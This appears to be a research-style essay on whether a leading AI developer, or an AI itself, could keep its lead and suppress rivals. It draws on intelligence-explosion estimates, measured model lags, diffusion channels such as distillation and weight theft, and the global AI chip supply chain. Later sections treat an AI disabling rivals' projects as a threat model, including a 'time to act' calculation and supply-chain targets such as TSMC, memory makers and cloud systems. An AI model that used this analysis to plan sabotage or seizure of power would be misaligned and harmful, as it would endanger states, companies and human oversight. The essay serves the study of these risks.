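Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was already five times richer. The strongest policy, called full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. At full strength, it prevented the gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. In the remaining explosion cases, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years. When applied earlier, it prevented the gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases.

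This result also depends on Sytsma's assumptions. Full-strength denial lowers λx by 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so denial is too weak to turn most self-reinforcing leads into shrinking ones. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research might succeed more often, but it might also start a war, which the model leaves out.

### How likely is a software intelligence explosion?

Whether λx is positive depends largely on what happens when AI does the research that improves AI. AI's abilities might then grow rapidly, which is called an *intelligence explosion*. If better algorithms, data and training methods could sustain that growth without more chips, it would be a *software intelligence explosion*. This kind matters most for a short lead because a developer could use each improvement almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build.

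Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assumed that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.

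In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and r is about 1.7. Mathematically, efficiency in this second case becomes infinite after eight months, but in reality r would fall as software approached its physical limits.

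The value of r also affects whether a lead grows. If a leader and a follower have equally many chips, the leader pulls away only if growth is faster than exponential, which here means an r above 1. If r is below 1, the follower gains on the leader in relative terms even without copying. Copying and leaks also help the follower, so the technology gap widens on its own only if r is far enough above 1 to outweigh them.

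Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, including 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised the likely range to between 1 and 4 because these estimates measure efficiency and miss most gains in what AI can do. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which the AI researchers in their scenario would not have.

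A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its exact numbers. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, rising to about 75% if AI also designs better chips and about 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well.

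The main dispute is over experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among its co-authors. It cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. It calculates that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

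The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who draw a more cautious conclusion from them. In their Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they point out that research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AIs to design them. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input. If it stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, the extra researchers count for only a third as much. Every estimate of r must then be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.9 to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, too low to sustain the explosion.

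Researchers have not settled whether that correction is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite results from two versions of one model. In the basic version, AI researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing power, but they can hardly do so in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Eth and Davidson hope that AI researchers could learn enough from small experiments, and OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to test this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

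Another objection is that the standard model treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that, in this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit progress. If only capability improves, AI spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

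Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so if Ho and Whitfill are right about experiments, the chance of an explosion is lower than 49%.

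The recent estimates therefore put the chance that r exceeds 1 at around even, before anyone allows for copying and leaks. This makes Sytsma's 62.5% for a self-reinforcing technology gap look high. Sytsma reached the upper limit of 0.50 by using Eth and Davidson's figures for how much automation would speed up research:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software in logarithms, and the 4 is the factor by which automated research speeds it up. The 0.5 is the share of software progress that matters for the technology gap. The 0.25 is the share of the speed-up that the follower cannot copy, a value Sytsma assumed for simplicity. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automated its own research a few months later, most of the difference would disappear.

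### A temporary lead

An explosion could still put a leader far ahead for a while. Suppose the follower automates its research six months after the leader does. If the leader's AI progresses at three times today's pace during those six months, the leader will be ahead by a year and a half of progress at today's pace when the follower starts. At ten times today's pace, it will be ahead by five years of such progress. As with Kokotajlo's cars, the follower is still only six months behind in time, but the leader may be able to do much more than the follower can.

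This lead would not last forever. Davidson and Houlden assume a ceiling on how good software can get with a fixed number of chips, and guess that it lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The leader slows down as it nears the ceiling, while the follower keeps improving. Unless the leader has more chips or keeps improving its hardware faster, the follower eventually catches up. A software explosion would therefore give the leader a period, perhaps of months, in which it would have to prevent this.

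### Being richer and being able to stop others

Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance". The model includes no weapons and no attacks by the leader on the follower. Sytsma assumes that AI stays under its operators' control, so the leader is a bloc of people using AI, not an AI with its own aims. Sytsma leaves open whether great wealth would lead to political or military dominance.

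Wealth on this scale would help. A leader that was a hundred times richer than the follower and spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend more in one year than the follower earned in nine years, so it could outbid the follower for almost every chip on the open market. Chan and colleagues think that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they add that even a superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments and supply chains take time. They also think that the spread of AI abilities to other countries could preserve existing checks on power.

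But economic dominance is relative, whereas suppression requires keeping every rival below some absolute level of ability. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income may still be able to build dangerous AI, but later. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls a hundredfold in about three years and four months, even if chips get no cheaper. If the follower can learn of these improvements, being a hundred times poorer delays it by only that long.

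The United States has an economy hundreds of times the size of North Korea's and did not prevent it from building nuclear weapons. It could have won a war, but no American government was willing to accept the consequences. To do better, a leader in AI would need both money and a way to find and disable other countries' projects without such severe consequences, and it would have to develop that method before they caught up.

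## Measured gaps between leading AI developers and their followers

All of these models take the length of the leader's head start as an input. Kokotajlo treated a one-year lead as normal, and Sytsma tried head starts of 3 to 24 months. In 2026 the leading companies are within a few months of one another, and most estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese AI models three to eight months behind them.

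Analysts calculate most of these figures by taking the score of a follower's best model on some test and finding when the leader first had a model that scored as well. The time since then is the *lag*, and it depends heavily on the choice of test.

### The leading companies

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

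The top companies are almost level on this index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in early September.

The ranking also changes often. In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, slightly higher than that month's models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7. These differences are well within the margin of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a range of 154 to 165, a span equal to about nine months of progress. An AI trying to stop every rival would first have to stop companies that might not be behind it.

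### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or *weights*, anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so its abilities remain available to any group with enough chips to run it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the open-weight lag, about three months. It uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

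Epoch AI evens out these jumps by repeating the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better in more than 95% of resampled versions of the data. By that rule the average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates the lag at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

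According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, open-source AI's lag on the main Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a similar trend line, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

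Open models lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. If so, the lag on public benchmarks understates the lag in general ability.

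### Chinese and American models

Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The measured gap between developers can depend heavily on the choice of tests, as the evaluation of one Chinese model in spring 2026 shows. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. The gap was wider on CAISI's private software test, where DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and on a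 set of hacking challenges, where they scored 32% and 71%. CAISI also fitted a single scale to all the results, on which GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high.

A gap looks small on tests where both sides score close to the maximum. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). However, a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

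Another problem with the usual lag is that it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A leader planning to stop its rivals needs to know when they will reach its own level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score. But on current trends, the two fastest Chinese developers would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its launch. Chinese models as a whole would take 11 months.

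Followers can catch up sooner in a single skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader set of hacking tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the open-weight lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Hacking is one of the skills an AI would need to sabotage other projects, and its targets would need it to defend themselves.

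### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare released models, so they underestimate the leader's lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its restricted launch. The first model of similar ability that the public could use, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Dating that level of ability from Fable 5's release therefore puts it up to three and a half months too late, although the February version may have been weaker than the version Anthropic later described.

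Followers have unreleased models too, so the correction for unreleased models is the difference between leaders' and followers' release delays. It probably favours the leaders. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the gap, and that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of those models' hacking and weapons-related abilities.

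### How followers catch up

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its leader to followers. In AI it happens through several channels, and a leader can close some of them more easily than others.

Publication has been the most open way for followers to learn from leading developers. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. American companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and the compute used to train it. But developers of open-weight models still publish the trained models, and often describe how they made them.

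Employees who move between AI companies bring knowledge that the companies no longer publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. By April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark model was within about two months of the best released model on Epoch AI's index. Hiring explains only part of Meta's progress, because it also had a great many chips.

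Rivals can also rediscover an idea themselves, especially once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, with an account of its method, 130 days later, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model the same day. Rediscovery is slower when nobody knows there is anything to find. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that stayed almost completely secret until three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently published it in 1977.

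Distillation needs only access to a stronger model's outputs. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House Homeland Security Committee, whose investigation drew on the advisory, writes that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

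It is unclear how much of the catching up distillation explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said that the US government saw distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 found that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation might explain this, but so might followers already knowing which direction to take. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

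A rival that stole the leader's model weights could end its lead in a day. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a large hard drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they were on the open internet about a week later. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that no company could yet protect them from the most capable states. But a thief needs chips to run the stolen model and cannot learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. If the leader keeps improving, the thief has to steal again or start falling behind.

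The last channel is that a given ability needs less compute every year, and no leader can do much about it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute required halves about every eight months. Eth and Davidson's more recent figure is six months. At these rates, a follower six months behind can match the leader's six-month-old model with 50% to 60% of the compute the leader used, if it has learned the better methods.

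Individual cases can be far more extreme. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, after about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Six and a half months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or one eighty-sixth as much. But Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its ability. A month after Grok 4, GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly an eighth of the compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and distillation may have saved Kimi's developer, Moonshot, some of the work.

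### Signs that leads may widen

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The speed of this rise matters more than the 26% figure, which is weak evidence of who is ahead because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and other developers don't have to use the same method.

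Even so, if AI did its 26% share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do two thirds of the work to triple the pace this way. This calculation leaves out that AI can also speed up the work people still lead, and that a shortage of chips for experiments could slow everything down.

The leaders are also increasing their use of compute faster than at least one important follower. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's training compute thus grew a little more than twofold a year, while that of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so they can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model.

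A third advantage comes from user feedback. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continually training their models on it. Developers who release weights for others to run see much less of this feedback. This would be a real-world example of the loop in Sytsma's model, in which wider use improves the technology.

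The measured lags have not clearly widened yet. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but the British estimate of the lag in hacking fell. Neither estimate could have captured much of an acceleration that began in February, because a new model takes months to train and test. Followers are also automating research. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at the top on a test of writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster.

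### How long a six-month lead leaves

Suppose that an AI could disable its rivals' projects at some fixed level of ability, 14 points above the leader's present score on Epoch AI's index. The follower is 7 points behind the leader, or six months at 14 points a year. The leader's time to act runs from the day it reaches that level to the day the follower does:

time to act = (7 + 14)/f − 14/l,

where f and l are the yearly gains of the follower and the leader.

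If both gain 14 points a year, the leader arrives after 12 months and the follower after 18, so the leader has six months to act. If the leader progresses three times as fast and the follower does not speed up, the leader arrives after four months and has 14 months.

The third row of the table assumes that the follower also speeds up once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. It reaches that level after six months and covers the remaining 14 points in another four months.

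| Assumption | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 14 points a year | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leader gains 42, follower 14 | Month 4 | Month 18 | 14 months |
| Leader gains 42, follower also 42 from month 6 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |

A faster leader therefore gains time only if the follower cannot repeat the acceleration. If the follower can, only the distance between them grows, as with Kokotajlo's cars. In the third row, the leader is 21 points ahead when the follower arrives, compared with 7 in the first.

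If the leader speeds up only after reaching the critical level, the follower still reaches it six months later. If the follower steals the leader's weights, the leader's time to act shrinks to however long the follower needs to get them running.

### Secrecy and attack

All the measured lags come from a market in which leaders sell access to their models, researchers change jobs freely and several companies give their weights away. If a leader stopped selling access, the lag would probably grow, because followers could no longer train their models on its outputs. But the leader would also lose income and user feedback, and a sudden withdrawal might warn its rivals. The 1973 encryption method stayed secret partly because its discoverers never put it on sale.

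Secrecy also hides followers' progress. A government project that never releases a model has no score on any index, so a leader could believe it was six months ahead of everyone when it had that lead only over developers that release their models. The leader would need spies or hacking to detect the secret project.

An attack would change followers' goals. Companies now spend much of their compute on serving customers and design many of their models to be cheap. A state that feared for its independence could take over the chips of several companies and use them all for one training run. It could also try much harder to steal the leader's weights. These efforts would shorten the lag, while the loss of chips, staff or data centres in the attack would lengthen it, and it is unclear from present measurements which effect would be larger. A follower that expected to lose its laboratory could also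 publish the weights of its best model first, and the attacker would then have to find every copy.

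## Where the world's AI chips are and who makes them

Model weights are useless without chips to run them, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied over the internet. A suppressor that could not find every copy of a model might still be able to deny its rivals the hardware.

### Counting the chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips to *H100-equivalents* by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses the chips' rated speeds, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

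Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave the first version of this count, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of the increase since then probably comes from including one more quarter of sales, since the main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last three months of 2025.

Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed a little, to a factor of 2.6 in the latest year that Li measured in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies together had sold by the end of 2025. The world's stock has therefore probably more than doubled since the last full count.

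Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using what managers tell investors, and divides by an estimated price for each model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, but the comparison is only a partial check because Epoch AI took the disclosure into account when it estimated Hopper prices. For Google's chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which manages their production, and for Huawei's, it starts from outside analysts' estimates.

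Errors of this size matter to anyone trying to find every chip. A 10% error in a count of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than the world's largest data centre holds.

The count also excludes gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and most chips from small designers. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others, so it misses older chips. But it includes chips that owners have retired or not yet installed. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

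Epoch AI counts smuggled chips in the world total but not in China's. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That is a tiny share of the world's stock but perhaps a tenth of what Chinese companies openly own.

### Owners and users

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining quarter or so, equivalent to almost 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, belonged to smaller cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and many other buyers.

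Five per cent is still about a million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with that many could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A suppressor trying to keep China below GPT-4's level would have to deal with nearly all of these chips.

The companies that own most of the chips often don't train the leading models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 31% of all the capacity sold. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers or run smaller developers' models. Its owners could switch some of it to training, though chips spread across many buildings are harder to use for one large run.

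OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Google and xAI are also its competitors. If Anthropic's AI destroyed Google's data centres, it would destroy some of the hardware it was running on, which Google could also switch off.

### From design to electricity

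Among the companies that design AI chips, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Google about 22%, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. AMD, Amazon and Huawei were far behind. An attack on the designers would delay the next generation of chips, but factories already have the designs for the current one.

The factory then uses *lithography* machines to print the circuits on silicon wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that manufacturers need for the densest chips. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, and a factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more.

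TSMC, a Taiwanese company, prints AI chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. These chips drive around a third of its revenue (Morgan, 2026). Samsung and Intel also have factories with ASML's most advanced machines, but they make few of the leading AI chips.

The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A manufacturer then packages the processor and memory together by mounting them on a thin piece of silicon, with thousands of tiny wires running between them. TSMC also does most of the packaging for AI chips, so losing that one company would stop both fabrication and packaging for most of the world's supply.

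The finished chips go into data centres, where they are much less concentrated. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than 3% of all the capacity sold so far. The electricity supply is even more dispersed, and no single company provides all of it. The chips in Epoch AI's January count would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and cooling and other equipment would roughly double that. Cutting a site's power would leave its chips intact, so the site could restart once engineers repaired the line or brought in generators.

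### Stock and supply

With control of ASML or TSMC, a suppressor could limit the supply of new chips, but not rivals' use of the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how slowly the stock would run down. Suppose that it has been tripling every year, that all supply then stops, and that every chip lasts exactly L years. After t years, the share of computing power still working is

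1 − 3^−(L − t).

If chips last five years, 89% of the stock is left three years after the supply stops and 67% after four, and the last chips fail at the end of the fifth. These shares are high because most of the stock is new when the supply stops. In a real shortage, the stock would probably last longer. Companies replace working chips partly because newer ones are cheaper to run, and they would have no reason to do so if there were no newer ones to buy.

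Better software would also make up for some of the lost chips. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues found, it would fall 64-fold in four years. A rival with two thirds of its chips left could then do work that would have taken about 43 times its original stock with the old software. Progress would probably be slower than this, because researchers also need chips for experiments, but cutting off the supply would not hold rivals at their present level.

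It would do more to widen a lead. If a leader and a rival started with equal stocks of chips and only the leader's stock kept tripling each year, the leader would have nine times as many after two years. But the leader would have to keep the factories running and decide who got the chips they made.

How long rivals would need to rebuild depends on which step they had lost. A data centre takes about two years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, even though it already had the designs, experienced engineers and access to ASML's machines. ASML would be much harder to replace. It delivered its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2018. If ASML disappeared, though, the machines already in factories would keep printing chips for as long as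 their owners could maintain them.

### China's separate chain

China has no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and has been building its own supply chain. It has a domestic company at almost every step, but each is well behind its foreign competitors.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google | Huawei, three to four years behind Nvidia |
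| Lithography | ASML | No extreme ultraviolet machines likely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, with about half TSMC's transistor density |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |

Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, about 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce that year.

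Even that figure overstates how independent Huawei is. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. China's supply chain also has its own bottlenecks, since SMIC makes the processors for both Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

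The Chinese government seems willing to accept a shortage for the sake of independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million imported Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Yet Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

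One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred from this how much power the computers inside could draw. They ruled out one zone of the campus because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI servers. In other images, coloured smears on the fans indicated that they were turning and that the buildings were therefore in use.

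To convert the site's power into a number of chips, Cottier and Bye combined the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's sales. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's total. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000. As the wide range shows, satellite evidence can establish that a large AI site exists but is much less precise about what is inside. Horinger held only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold, so even in China most of the stock is at other sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

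Chinese developers are learning to work with these chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the system already handles large-scale user traffic, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this is only weak evidence that China could train a frontier model on its own hardware. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek is also preparing a large order of Huawei chips for a roughly one-gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report covered by The Next Web in *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data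 centre*, though DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Electricity should be less of a problem, since China is adding generating capacity so fast that Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think it could help narrow the gap with the United States.

For now, Chinese companies also depend on chips they rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A suppressor could cut it off by taking control of the cloud companies' systems, without touching anything in China.

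### Easy and hard targets

The supply chain would be a good target for an AI that wanted only to delay its rivals. Halting production at TSMC and the three memory makers would stop most of the growth in the world's computing power, and rivals would need years to restore production. But the AI would have to strike in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose governments treat these factories as vital to their security. China's supply chain would be largely unaffected, and SMIC, now a minor producer of AI chips, would become one of the most important in the world. Stopping SMIC as well would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state on its own territory.

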